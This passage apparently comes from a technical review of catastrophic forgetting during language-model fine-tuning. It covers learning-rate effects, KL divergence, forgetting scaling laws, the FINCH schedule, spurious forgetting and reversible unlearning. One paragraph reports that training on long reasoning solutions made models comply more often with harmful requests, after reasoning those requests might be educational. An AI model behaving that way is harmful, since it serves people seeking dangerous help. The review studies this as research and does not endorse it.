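The capacity and sharpness explanations both predict that a model will forget more after longer pretraining. But if SmolLM3 had forgotten more because it was running out of capacity, we would expect its forgetting to increase gradually over trillions of tokens, and instead it jumped when the learning rate changed. This evidence against the capacity explanation isn't decisive, because a model's loss usually drops quickly while the learning rate decays, so the model may also be storing information faster then.

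An experiment by Marek and Cho is harder to explain by capacity. They pretrained their small English models at different learning rates before training them on Spanish. The models pretrained at higher rates forgot less, even though they had the same size and pretraining loss, the two measures Marek and Cho used to judge spare capacity. Watts and colleagues likewise found that models pretrained with SAM forgot less than ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

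Decay can't explain everything either. In the small-model experiments by Springer and colleagues, every pretraining run ended at a learning rate of zero, yet the longer runs still produced more fragile models. Decay may still have contributed, because their cosine schedule stretched with the run. The model trained on 128 billion tokens spent 32 times as many steps at any given low rate as the one trained on 4 billion, and the results on shorter decay suggest that the number of low-rate steps matters.

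Researchers also disagree about how much sharpness explains. When Springer and colleagues moved the weights a long way, the loss rose well above the level predicted from the curvature at the starting point, and they concluded that sharpness was not a sufficient explanation. Watts and colleagues found that the same kind of prediction was usually too high. The two groups used different models and fine-tuning data, so curvature seems to be a rough guide that can underestimate or overestimate the loss.

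The capacity and sharpness explanations are compatible. A flatter starting point can reduce avoidable damage, but it can't make a tiny model hold two languages that it couldn't learn together. Capacity would then set the minimum forgetting for a given gain on the new task, and sharpness would influence how far a model exceeds that minimum in practice. For models with billions of parameters, the pretraining experiments support the sharpness explanation more directly, since nobody has shown that such models have run out of capacity.

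### Why longer pretraining helped the counting models

In Jain and colleagues' counting experiments, longer pretraining had the opposite effect, raising the accuracy that survived fine-tuning at 10⁻⁵ from 73.7% to 97.5%.

Capacity may account for part of the difference. Web text always contains more facts to store, whereas the grammar could generate endless new strings without changing the rules for counting letters. Extra pretraining on the grammar may therefore have refined the model's counter without using much more capacity.

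The fine-tuning task was also unusually close to the pretraining data, since the model could already count b's. In the linear network studied by Springer and colleagues, the damage to each feature is roughly the square of the difference between the strengths the old and new tasks need. If both tasks need each feature at the same strength, fine-tuning does no damage, however long pretraining lasted.

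Accuracy can also miss damage that shows up in the loss, because a model's correct answer changes only when a wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one. If longer pretraining widened the right answer's lead, the model could keep its accuracy even while its loss rose. This can't be the full explanation, because OLMo-1B's accuracy also fell after overtraining.

The similarity between the tasks seems the most likely reason, though no one has tested this. One could test it by pretraining the counting models on many more tasks until they ran out of capacity, or by fine-tuning them on an unrelated task, and seeing whether longer pretraining still helped. Even in the original experiment, the two models performed almost equally badly at a fine-tuning learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

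### Narrow data and distant answers

The fine-tuning data itself may be the problem. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) starts from the idea that a model represents far more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. When the model reads one feature, it also picks up a little of every other active feature, in proportion to how much their directions overlap. This causes few errors over varied text because any two features are seldom active together.

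A narrow dataset repeatedly activates the same few features. Chen and colleagues argue that training then merges their directions, which does little harm on the new task but causes errors on general text, where those features need to stay distinct. They also argue that replay only partly solves this, because no practical sample covers all the rare features. That is a reasonable objection to judging replay by average scores. However, their derivation assumes idealised weights in which each row corresponds to exactly one feature, which is not true of real networks.

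In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue instead that forgetting depends on which solution training finds. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, using supervised fine-tuning in some runs and reinforcement learning in others. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's earlier ability. They found that forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task.

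To study this more closely, they trained a small network on images of clothing and handwritten digits. For the digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and tested whether it could still recognise clothing.

Many different sets of labels solve this task, and some are much further from the base model than others. Say the base network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.18, and the odd digits share the remaining 0.1. If reinforcement learning, which trains on the network's own answers, rescales the even digits' probabilities to 0.2 each, the divergence of the new predictions from the old is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. Supervised fine-tuning that labels every even digit 0 is equally accurate, but the divergence is ln(1/0.18), or about 1.71.

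In the image experiment, a curve based on the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%, and changes in activations for 52% to 55%. Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated the correct labels closest to the base network's own predictions. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the choice of answers mattered more than the training method. In the language models, the curve accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

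They also found signs of preservation inside the models. They compared the fine-tuned and base models' representations of Wikipedia paragraphs, using a similarity score where 1 means no change. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, at similar accuracy on the new task. They say they can't explain why a larger divergence on one task should damage others.

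Rojas Nunez and colleagues found in their circuit study that reinforcement learning was accompanied by a larger divergence but less damage. This doesn't necessarily contradict the point above, because they measured divergence on the tasks used to test forgetting, not on the new task.

Shenfeld and colleagues also provide some evidence against the capacity explanation. When they repeated supervised fine-tuning with Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the larger models lost just as much of their earlier ability in reaching high accuracy on the science questions. Extra capacity may not help much if nothing in the training leads the model to keep its old behaviour.

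### How these factors change the cost of a learning rate

None of this makes the learning rate irrelevant. Watts and colleagues approximate the rise in pretraining loss after fine-tuning as

½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance the weights moved and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction. Pretraining affects κ. The new data and the training objective affect the direction of the move, and therefore κ as well. The learning rate mainly affects the distance, which in the small models of Springer and colleagues was roughly proportional to it. With the same curvature, halving the rate would cut the damage to about a quarter. SAM's best result, a fivefold reduction, would be worth about as much as moving the weights 2.2 times less far. The formula is only approximate, but it explains why a rate that does little harm to one base model can ruin another.

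The KL result leaves a role for the learning rate. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the rate from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ in the image experiment, and the runs still followed a single curve, so the rate affected forgetting largely by changing the divergence.

Replay makes the learning rate matter less, but even with replay, Marek and Cho found less forgetting at lower rates. Springer and colleagues found that models fine-tuned at higher rates began to suffer from overtraining after fewer pretraining tokens. A lower rate could delay the problem, sometimes at the expense of the new task. Lowering the rate can't add capacity, though, so a model that is already full will have to lose some of what it learned before to learn anything new.

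## How forgetting grows over a run, and whether small steps can replace short runs

A lower learning rate makes the weights move less at each step, but the model then usually needs more steps to learn the new task. If a run at a tenth of the rate needs ten times as many steps, the lower rate may not protect anything. Whether it does depends on how forgetting builds up during a run, and on whether the learning rate and the number of steps have separate effects or matter only through their product.

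### Curves of forgetting

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to forgetting in Llama 2 7B chat. The model trained with LoRA on either instructions or recent news articles. Forgetting was the cross-entropy between the base model's predictions and the fine-tuned model's on Wikipedia text, so it was above zero even before training. With P trained parameters and n steps, the formula is

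F(P, n) = F_max − c · [(a/P)^α + (b/n)^β]^ρ

The fitted exponents were α = 0.035, β = 0.147 and ρ = 7.69 for the instructions, and 0.046, 0.104 and 7.60 for the news. The bracket shrinks as n grows, so forgetting rises quickly at first and then levels off. The formula explained 96% and 98% of the variation, but the data covered only steps 50 to 260. With so many constants, the formula could fit almost any smooth curve over that short range, and the levelling off beyond step 260 is an extrapolation.

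A straight line fitted nearly as well, with forgetting rising by about 0.17 on the instructions and 0.11 on the news for each 0.1 drop in fine-tuning loss. Kalajdzievski concluded that neither stopping early nor training fewer parameters could avoid the forgetting that came with a given gain on the new task. However, the experiment varied the number of steps and the number of trained parameters, not the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues later found that higher rates cause more forgetting at the same loss, so each rate probably has its own line.

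Accuracy can hide much of this change. After 200 steps on the instructions, the model's score on a set of hard science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%. But the model gave the same answer as the base model on 67.2% of them, so it had become right on some questions and wrong on others.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, studied full fine-tuning on a larger scale. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including scientific papers, emails and code. In all, they planned 1,500 runs. They found that the loss on pretraining text rose throughout a run, and they predicted its final value with

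L_after = L_before + A · D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

Here D is the number of distinct tokens in the fine-tuning dataset, N is the model's size, and p is the share of pretraining data mixed in. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. The exponent β ranged from 0.10 for Wikipedia to 0.48 for old books, so a hundred times more data multiplied the middle term by about 1.6 for Wikipedia and about 9 for old books.

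For scientific papers, the fitted constants imply that the smallest model's loss rises by about 0.22 after fine-tuning on 300,000 tokens and by 0.68 after 30 million. This supports the idea that forgetting grows more slowly than the amount of training, but only indirectly, because Bethune and colleagues evaluated each model at the point where it did best on held-out text from the new dataset. Models took more steps to reach that point on larger datasets, and the researchers think the extra steps caused the extra forgetting.

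The average prediction error of 0.49% is a percentage of the whole loss. If the loss is about 3, the error is about 0.015, or about 15% of a 0.1 rise in loss.

The formula also predicts less forgetting in larger models, with α between 0.32 and 0.81. This doesn't conflict with Kalajdzievski's finding that forgetting increases with the number of trained parameters, because those were LoRA parameters added to a single model. Some of the benefit of size may come from the larger models' lower learning rates. Bethune and colleagues set the rate to a thirtieth of each model's peak pretraining rate, or about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ for the three smaller models and 10⁻⁵ for the two larger ones.

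The constant E, about 0.05 to 0.06, is the rise that remains no matter how small the dataset or how large the model. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining ended at a very low rate, and fine-tuning at a higher constant rate undid some of the benefit of that decay. The same would happen if the model continued training on pretraining data at that higher rate. A small part of what they measured as forgetting therefore had little to do with the new material.

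Their results with replay suggest that a high step count needn't do damage either. Runs with more replay took more steps to reach their best point on the new data but caused less forgetting. For scientific papers, B is 544, so adding 1% pretraining data has the same effect in the formula as making the model 6.4 times larger, and cuts the middle term to about a quarter. This also weakens Kalajdzievski's conclusion that learning unavoidably causes forgetting, at least for developers who can add replay.

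### Why a lower rate needs a longer run

When Marek and Cho trained their small English models on Spanish to a fixed loss, the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps stayed about constant at low rates. Below a certain rate, lowering it further and training longer did not reduce forgetting any more. This is because gradient descent with small enough steps closely follows gradient flow, a smooth curve that follows the downhill direction at every point. Halving the rate then halves the distance covered per step, so the model needs twice as many steps to reach the same place.

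For the bowl-shaped loss in the matched-loss comparison, the product of learning rate and number of steps settles quickly as the rate falls. With a curvature of 1, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. Covering 90% of the distance takes about 22 steps at a rate of 0.1, 229 at 0.01 and 2,301 at 0.001, which gives products of about 2.19, 2.29 and 2.30.

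Noise from random batches helps explain why lowering the learning rate protects the old task at first. The random movement caused by this noise grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If the learning rate is cut to a hundredth and training runs for a hundred times as many steps, the random movement falls to a tenth, while the steady movement stays the same. After a few such cuts, there is little random movement left to remove, and the remaining movement is what the model needs to learn Spanish.

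Small steps can therefore only partly replace a short run. They avoid the extra damage that large steps cause, but not the damage along the training path itself. To reduce that damage, a developer has to stop sooner and accept a worse result on the new task, or change the path, for example with replay. The evidence comes from models with six million parameters and a single pair of languages, so the benefit of small steps could run out at quite a different rate in a large model.

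Many developers also fix the number of epochs before choosing a learning rate. Lowering the rate then lowers the product of rate and step count, so the model stops earlier on its training path. Comparing rates this way can make a low rate seem to preserve pretrained mechanisms when it has mainly prevented learning.

### A limit on forgetting per step

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* proposes changing the rate during the run instead. It starts from an upper limit on how much a single step of plain gradient descent can raise the loss on old tasks:

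ΔL_old ≤ C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L

L is the loss on the current fine-tuning batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. The three-step proof assumes that the inputs and weights stay bounded and that the activation functions are smooth.

1. The average rise in old-task loss can't exceed the largest change in the log-probability of any old answer.
2. A Taylor expansion limits that change to a constant times the distance the weights move, plus another constant times the distance squared. For gradient descent, the distance is η‖g‖, where g is the gradient.
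3. The gradient depends on the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the target ones. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about probability distributions, shows that this gap is at most √(2L), so ‖g‖ is at most a constant times √L.

With a constant learning rate, the limit is highest when the loss is highest, usually near the start. If the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the main term falls to a quarter of its initial value. This fits the early feature drift that Rofin and colleagues observed. Ordinary schedules also tend to reach their highest learning rates fairly early, soon after warm-up.

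The paper's schedule, called FINCH, sets the rate to

η = min(η_base / √(L̄ + ε), η_max)

L̄ is a running average of the batch loss, ε is a small number that prevents division by zero, and the cap η_max is 5 × 10⁻⁵. In the same example, the rate would start low and rise fourfold unless it reached the cap. High-loss examples contribute fully to the gradient, unlike in methods that give difficult words less weight. This matters when the difficult words are the names and facts the model is supposed to learn.

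An upper limit on forgetting doesn't show what causes it, and the actual amount could be far lower. The researchers don't claim their limit is tight. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.99, the gap in step 3 is 0.02 and √(2L) is 0.14, about seven times as large. At a probability of 0.1, the gap is 1.8 and √(2L) is 2.15, only about 1.2 times as large. The limit is therefore proportionally much looser late in training than early on.

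Adding up the limits over a run also shows that, in theory, the schedule can change little. When steps are small enough to follow gradient flow, the schedule determines how fast the model moves along the path, but not which losses it passes through. The sum of η√L is then the same for any schedule that stops at the same loss. FINCH can reduce only the second term, which is proportional to the square of η√L. For a given total and number of steps, a sum of squares is smallest when every step contributes equally. Two steps that contribute 2 each give 8, while steps of 3 and 1 give 10. FINCH makes the contributions equal, and taking more steps reduces the second term further. The bound therefore supports the same conclusion as the Spanish experiment, that smaller steps remove the extra forgetting caused by large steps but leave the basic forgetting.

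The experiments used AdamW, which the proof doesn't cover. AdamW largely cancels differences in gradient size, so a high loss doesn't necessarily produce a large step. If large gradients caused the forgetting, capping them should reduce it, but in one of the paper's controls, lowering the cap on the gradient's norm from 1 to 0.01 improved the average change on general tests only from −9.6 to −8.3 points. A cap of 0.0001 improved it to −4.6, but the model then learned little of the new task.

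This is probably because Adam adds a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to √v before dividing by it. In a model with four billion weights, a gradient of norm 0.001 averages about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ per weight, so the constant starts to shrink the steps much only around that norm. Very strict caps on the gradient norm would then act like a lower learning rate. FINCH's benefit in practice probably comes from keeping the learning rate low early in the run rather than from the link between loss and gradient size in the proof.

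### FINCH and a small fixed rate

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on facts about 200 fictional authors. The change in general ability is the average change on four tests, two of common sense, one of broad knowledge and one of following instructions (IFEval). Other runs covered university chemistry and Galician, a language with little pretraining data. The first number in each cell below is the score on the new task, and the second is the change in general ability in percentage points. For Galician, the first number compares the quality of the fine-tuned model's Galician with the base model's, counting ties as partial wins.

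| Model and new task | Standard fine-tuning | Small fixed rate | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, new facts | 83.5% / −9.6 | 65.8% / −1.5 | 83.3% / +0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, chemistry | 62.5% / −10.9 | 56.7% / +0.6 | 65.0% / −1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, Galician | 89.0% / −14.3 | 77.5% / −0.7 | 90.0% / −2.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, new facts | 83.3% / −9.0 | 69.5% / −1.4 | 84.3% / −1.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, chemistry | 55.8% / −9.6 | 51.7% / −0.1 | 56.7% / +1.7 |
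| Llama-3-8B, Galician | 97.0% / −8.5 | 94.0% / −1.8 | 98.5% / −0.5 |

FINCH learned about as much as standard fine-tuning in every row and forgot much less. The paper reports a 93% reduction in forgetting, calculated by adding up the last number in each cell. The same calculation gives 92% for the small fixed rate, so FINCH's advantage over a small rate is almost entirely in how much the model learned. That advantage was largest for new facts.

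Forgetting was low at the small rate partly because the researchers chose the highest rate that kept the average loss of general ability below two points on validation data. They also trained the baselines for at most five epochs, which is 1,125 steps with 3,600 question-answer pairs in batches of 16. If rate × steps has to stay constant, a rate five times lower would need 25 epochs to get as far as the higher rate does in five. The 65.8% is therefore what a low rate achieves in a short run. The paper doesn't test whether a longer run would have caught up with FINCH, or how much forgetting it would have caused.

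None of the baselines started at a low learning rate and raised it on a fixed schedule, which would show whether FINCH needs to track the loss. The FINCH result is still useful for developers with a fixed budget, because changing the order of high and low rates apparently preserved most of the general ability that standard fine-tuning lost.

On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model favors true answers over common misconceptions, Qwen3-4B lost 2.6 points after learning the new facts with FINCH, compared with 13.9 under standard fine-tuning. But the model's stated confidence became less reliable under both schedules.

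After Qwen3-4B learned the new facts through standard fine-tuning, its average answer on IFEval shrank from 1,721 characters to 572. The researchers suggest that this explains part of the drop in its score, since short answers can break instructions about length or format even if the model still understands them.

### When a lower rate did worse

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, report what looks like the opposite result. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long solutions that included the exploration and checking that led to each answer. The model scored 64.2% on IFEval before training, 54.3% after one epoch at 5 × 10⁻⁵, and 40.5% after one epoch at 10⁻⁵. The model trained at the lower rate also did worse on code and general knowledge, and gave less helpful answers to TruthfulQA questions.

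Longer training explains most of this. In the default run of eight epochs (640 steps) at a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, many scores fell sharply by step 20, then recovered and ended above the base model's. The lower-rate run seems to have stopped during the recovery.

The two runs can be compared by adding up the learning rate at each step. If both used the standard warm-up over the first tenth of the steps and then cosine decay to zero, the one-epoch run at 10⁻⁵ totals about 0.0004, which the default run would pass at about step 32. The columns below are ordered by this total, and the default run's scores are averages over three repetitions.

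| | Base | Default, step 20 | 10⁻⁵, one epoch | Default, step 40 | Default, step 80 | Default, step 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of learning rates | 0 | 0.00016 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 | 0.0024 | 0.016 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8% | 68.2% | 82.2% | 88.1% | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 15.5% | 34.4% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.8% | 29.3% | 41.8% | 40.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
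| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 61.8% | 40.8% | 58.6% | 69.5% | 71.5% | 74.2% |
| Instructions (IFEval) | 64.2% | 35.6% | 40.5% | 45.4% | 58.2% | 68.4% |
| Helpfulness (TruthfulQA) | 94.4% | 49.8% | 61.6% | 77.9% | 81.4% | 96.0% |

On eight of the nine tests Ren and colleagues used, the lower-rate run's score falls between the default run's scores at steps 20 and 40. On the ninth, science, it falls just outside that range. One would expect this if both runs followed roughly the same path and the lower-rate run had not gone as far. Stopping early on this path was harmful because the scores dipped before they rose.

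The match was worse after a second epoch at 10⁻⁵, when the sum would be about 0.0008. Scores for mathematics, code, science and knowledge were then almost the same as in the default run at step 40. But IFEval was 41.6% and helpfulness was 63.6%, both below their step-40 values despite the larger sum. The lower rate did not protect these abilities and may have prolonged the dip.

### Forgetting or an unfinished change of style

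The model's answers became much longer during the dip. On IFEval, the average length rose from 3,700 tokens to 28,300 at step 20, close to the limit of 32,768, and fell back to 3,800 by the end of training. On the knowledge test, it rose from about 900 tokens to 27,300. Many answers presumably hit the limit before reaching a conclusion. Ren and colleagues show one such answer, to a geometry problem at step 40, in which the model repeatedly noted that its approach was failing but did not try a simpler one.

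The recovery would also be hard to explain if training had overwritten the old abilities, because the dataset contained only mathematics and could hardly have retaught the model to follow formatting instructions or write code. Most of the dip probably came from the model copying the length of the worked solutions before it had learned to use their methods and finish its answers.

Answer length can't explain the whole dip. On AlpacaEval, where a separate model rates answers to ordinary requests, the average answer at step 20 was only 3,300 tokens, but the rating still fell from 0.53 to −1.94. The researchers tracked phrases that signal checking and backtracking but not the model's internal components, so they can't show which mechanisms survived the dip.

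Not every model recovered. Granite-4.1-8B fell from 55.2% to 26.5% on IFEval and was back up to only 42.3% by step 640, though its mathematics and code scores ended well above where they started. Qwen3-1.7B showed little or no gain on any test. After training on shorter solutions of mixed quality, Qwen3-14B scored 20.4% on code, down from 37.5%. A single early checkpoint therefore doesn't show whether a drop is temporary or lasting.

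Safety got worse as reasoning improved. Training on the long solutions made all three models tested more likely to comply with harmful requests, while training on the same problems with only the final explanations increased compliance much less. The models often began with a warning, then reasoned that the request might be for educational purposes, and answered it. They could apparently still recognize harmful requests, but recognizing them no longer led to refusal.

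Very long or aggressive training eventually damaged other abilities as well. Ren and colleagues extended the run to 16 epochs under three schedules:

| Schedule for 16 epochs | Sum of learning rates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ with cosine decay | 0.03 | stable or still improving on most tests |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵, constant | 0.06 | late decline on some tests outside mathematics |
| 10⁻⁴, constant | 0.12 | broad decline, including in mathematics |

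The damage increased with the sum, as it did in Jain and colleagues' letter-counting experiments. But the average rate also increased with the sum, so these runs can't separate the effects of the two.

The sum also leaves out which examples the model trains on at each step. In another comparison, Ren and colleagues trained for 640 steps with 32 examples per step, going through either 2,500 problems eight times or 20,000 problems once. Repetition gave better results on eight of the nine tests, including 63.4% against 59.8% on IFEval and 51.7% against 45.4% on code. It may have helped the model get through the change of style sooner. Models trained with the same learning rate for the same number of steps can therefore be at different stages of learning and show different amounts of apparent forgetting.

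## Whether brief retraining recovers lost abilities

The models in Ren and colleagues' experiments mostly regained their lost scores by training longer on the same mathematics problems. When a score doesn't return by itself, a relearning test such as reverse fine-tuning can help show whether the mechanism is still there.

### Savings and the control

Because some abilities are easy to learn, researchers have to compare the speed of recovery with that of a control, a model that is as similar as possible but never had the ability. The usual measure is called savings:

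savings = 1 − (steps to relearn ÷ steps the control needs to learn)

Savings of 100% would mean instant recovery, and zero means the fine-tuned model did no better than the control. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) traces the idea to Hermann Ebbinghaus's 1885 work on human memory.

In the letter-counting experiments, the control needed about 4,500 steps. Weakly relevant models took 3,000 steps in reverse fine-tuning, a saving of 33% (1 − 3,000/4,500). Strongly relevant models took at most 1,000 steps, a saving of at least 78%.

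These percentages depend on whether savings are counted in steps or in learning rate multiplied by steps. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the control succeeded only at the higher of two retraining rates. If a weakly relevant model recovered in 3,000 steps at a tenth of that rate, it needed 33% fewer steps than the control, but its learning rate multiplied by steps was 93% lower. Savings are easiest to interpret when both models retrain at the same rate.

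### Facts that survive a collapse in accuracy

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used a design that doesn't depend on speed. They retrained a model on half of the old material and tested it on the other half. They had first trained the model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They then taught it to answer questions about those people, and finally fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people.

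Within the first 150 steps of the final stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, few weights can have moved by more than about 0.00075 in that time.

At each checkpoint, the researchers retrained a copy of the model for one epoch on half of the old questions, then tested it on the other half, which covered different facts that this retraining couldn't have taught. The copy from step 150 still answered almost all of the test questions correctly, and the copy from the end of training, after 62,500 steps, answered 96% correctly.

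Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They argue that performance depends on underlying knowledge and on "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of request, and that the first steps of new training mainly disturb the alignment. The weight changes support this explanation. The first 150 steps changed the weights in much the same directions as the earlier question-answering training had, which suggests that these steps were undoing that training. Later steps changed the lowest layers in nearly perpendicular directions.

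The experiment is strong evidence that the facts survived, but weaker evidence that the mechanism that used them to answer questions did. One epoch on half of the old questions is probably thousands of steps, which is enough for a model to relearn question answering from scratch.

It's also puzzling that training on one set of questions should undo the ability to answer another set in the same format.

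### How new facts can hide old ones

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer an explanation. They pretrained a transformer on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. Each group's details, such as hometowns, came from its own lists. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose details all came from B's lists. Recall of A's facts collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on the new facts alone, and then slowly declined.

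Questions about the same attribute look alike, so an update for one new fact also moves the model's activations for the old ones. Early in fine-tuning, the updates for all the new facts shift the model in the same direction, towards answers on B's lists. Suppose Boston is the correct answer for someone in group A, and the model gives it a score of 6, the next-best city on A's list 3, and the best city on B's list 2. Adding 5 to every city on B's list raises its best city to 7, so the model answers wrongly, though Boston still leads the rest of A's list by three points. At the lowest point in the experiment, the model recalled 12% of A's facts, but the correct answer still ranked first on A's list for 86% of A's facts.

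To test this explanation, the researchers split the change in an old fact's scores since the start of fine-tuning into two parts:

z(t) − z(0) = c(t) + v(t)

Here c is the average change over all of A's facts about the same attribute, and v is the remaining change for each individual fact. Subtracting c removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The shared change c had hidden the facts, while the individual changes v were gradually damaging them.

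The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales activations to a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, a large shared shift leaves less room for the details that distinguish one fact from another. This doesn't hurt performance on the new facts until the model has learned their details. Training then reduces the shift, and the old facts become readable again. A simplified network without normalisation never recovered the old facts.

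Raising the learning rate made the collapse deeper. Changing the learning rate or batch size altered the number of steps it took to reach the lowest point by up to a factor of three, but accuracy on the new facts was always nearly the same at that point. Palit and colleagues therefore suggest that some of the extra forgetting at high learning rates, including what Rofin and colleagues found at matched loss, is reversible. This is plausible but untested, because Rofin and colleagues measured performance on general multiple-choice tests, not recall of facts.

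In OLMo 2 1B, a real language model, old facts came back during training only when the new ones were arbitrary, such as invented people with randomly assigned employers. When the new facts linked products to their manufacturers, the old ones never recovered. The kind of product partly predicts the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift probably stayed useful, which would explain why training didn't undo it.

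The researchers then removed the largest direction from the update to each weight matrix, which restored most of the old facts in both cases. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This recovery is better evidence than fast relearning because it involved no further training.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Much of the evidence on harsher training comes from unlearning, in which a developer trains a model to forget particular data. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) classify forgetting by whether it is catastrophic and whether it is reversible. It is catastrophic if performance also collapses on data the model was supposed to keep, and reversible if brief retraining nearly restores the original performance on the forgotten data. In their main experiments, they retrained the model on as much data as it had been trained to forget.

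Their main models were Yi-6B, trained to forget research abstracts and computer code, and Qwen2.5-7B, trained to forget mathematics problems. Their simplest method, gradient ascent, changes the weights to raise the loss on the unwanted data. They varied the learning rate and the number of successive unlearning requests.

The table shows the results for gradient ascent. Yi-6B's scores are its accuracy on the forgotten text, originally 78.9%. Qwen2.5-7B's scores are its accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, originally 80.1%.

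| Model | Learning rate | Requests | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 16.8% | 80.8% |
| Yi-6B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| Yi-6B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 | 36.3% | 70.5% |
| Yi-6B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 0.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 0.0% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
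| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 | 0.0% | 1.1% |

All four Qwen models scored zero after unlearning, but only two recovered with brief retraining. The model unlearned at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ with six requests recovered, but either raising the rate sixfold or increasing the number of requests to 100 prevented recovery. Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base also recovered less after unlearning at a higher rate. After 100 unlearning requests, both recovered fully if the rate had been 6 × 10⁻⁶ and hardly at all if it had been 5 × 10⁻⁵. Similarly, the compiled letter counter, a much smaller model, didn't regain its attention pattern after fine-tuning at the highest rate.

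In the Yi-6B rows, the rate also seems to matter more than the number of requests. Six requests at 3 × 10⁻⁵ did more lasting damage than a hundred at 3 × 10⁻⁶, even though the product of rate and requests was smaller. Multiplying the number of requests by the square of the rate puts the four rows in order of lasting damage, with values of 1, 2.8, 6 and 100 relative to the first. Luo and colleagues found the same combination in their grammar experiments, with steps in place of requests. But four results are too few to confirm the pattern, and the six-request model also had far less data to relearn from.

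"Irreversible" here means only that the ability didn't return within one fixed retraining budget. In the worst cases, the whole model had broken down. After relearning, the Yi-6B model in the fourth row scored 19.7% on a common-sense test with five choices per question, about what guessing would give.

### Measuring the damage before relearning

Xu and colleagues also looked for signs inside the model that would predict recovery. They compared the main direction in which each layer's activations varied before and after unlearning, and used centred kernel alignment to compare whole layers. Fisher information, the average squared gradient for each weight, showed how sensitive the predictions were to that weight. Their summary measure, the mean PCA distance, is

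d = (1/L) Σ √(Δ₁² + Δ₂²)

The sum runs over the model's L layers. Δ₁ and Δ₂ are how far a layer's average activation has moved along the two directions in which the original model's activations varied most. If every layer's average activation moved by 3 along the first direction and 4 along the second, the distance would be 5.

For Yi-6B after 100 requests, the distance on forgotten text was 9.6 at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 11.5 at 5 × 10⁻⁶. Relearning reduced these distances to 2.1 and 1.4. At 3 × 10⁻⁵ the distance was 133, and relearning reduced it only to 105. The distance before relearning therefore distinguished the reversible runs from the irreversible one, which accuracy alone could not do reliably.

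The distance predicts recovery much less reliably when the unlearning method changes. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ produced a distance of 1.79, and accuracy then recovered from 0.1% to 73.2%. Negative preference optimisation at 6 × 10⁻⁵ produced a smaller distance of 1.26, but accuracy recovered only to 43.6%. Developers would need to calibrate the distance for each model and method before using it to predict recovery.

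A bigger weakness is that Xu and colleagues define reversibility by the original model's score, not by how fast a model without the forgotten data would learn it. In one experiment, retraining on unrelated text raised Yi-6B's accuracy on the forgotten abstracts from zero to 65.7%. The unrelated text can't have retaught those abstracts, but it could have restored the general language skill that most of the score probably depends on. The results show that a total collapse can be reversible, but they are weaker evidence that the model still remembered specific documents.

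### Two studies with closer controls

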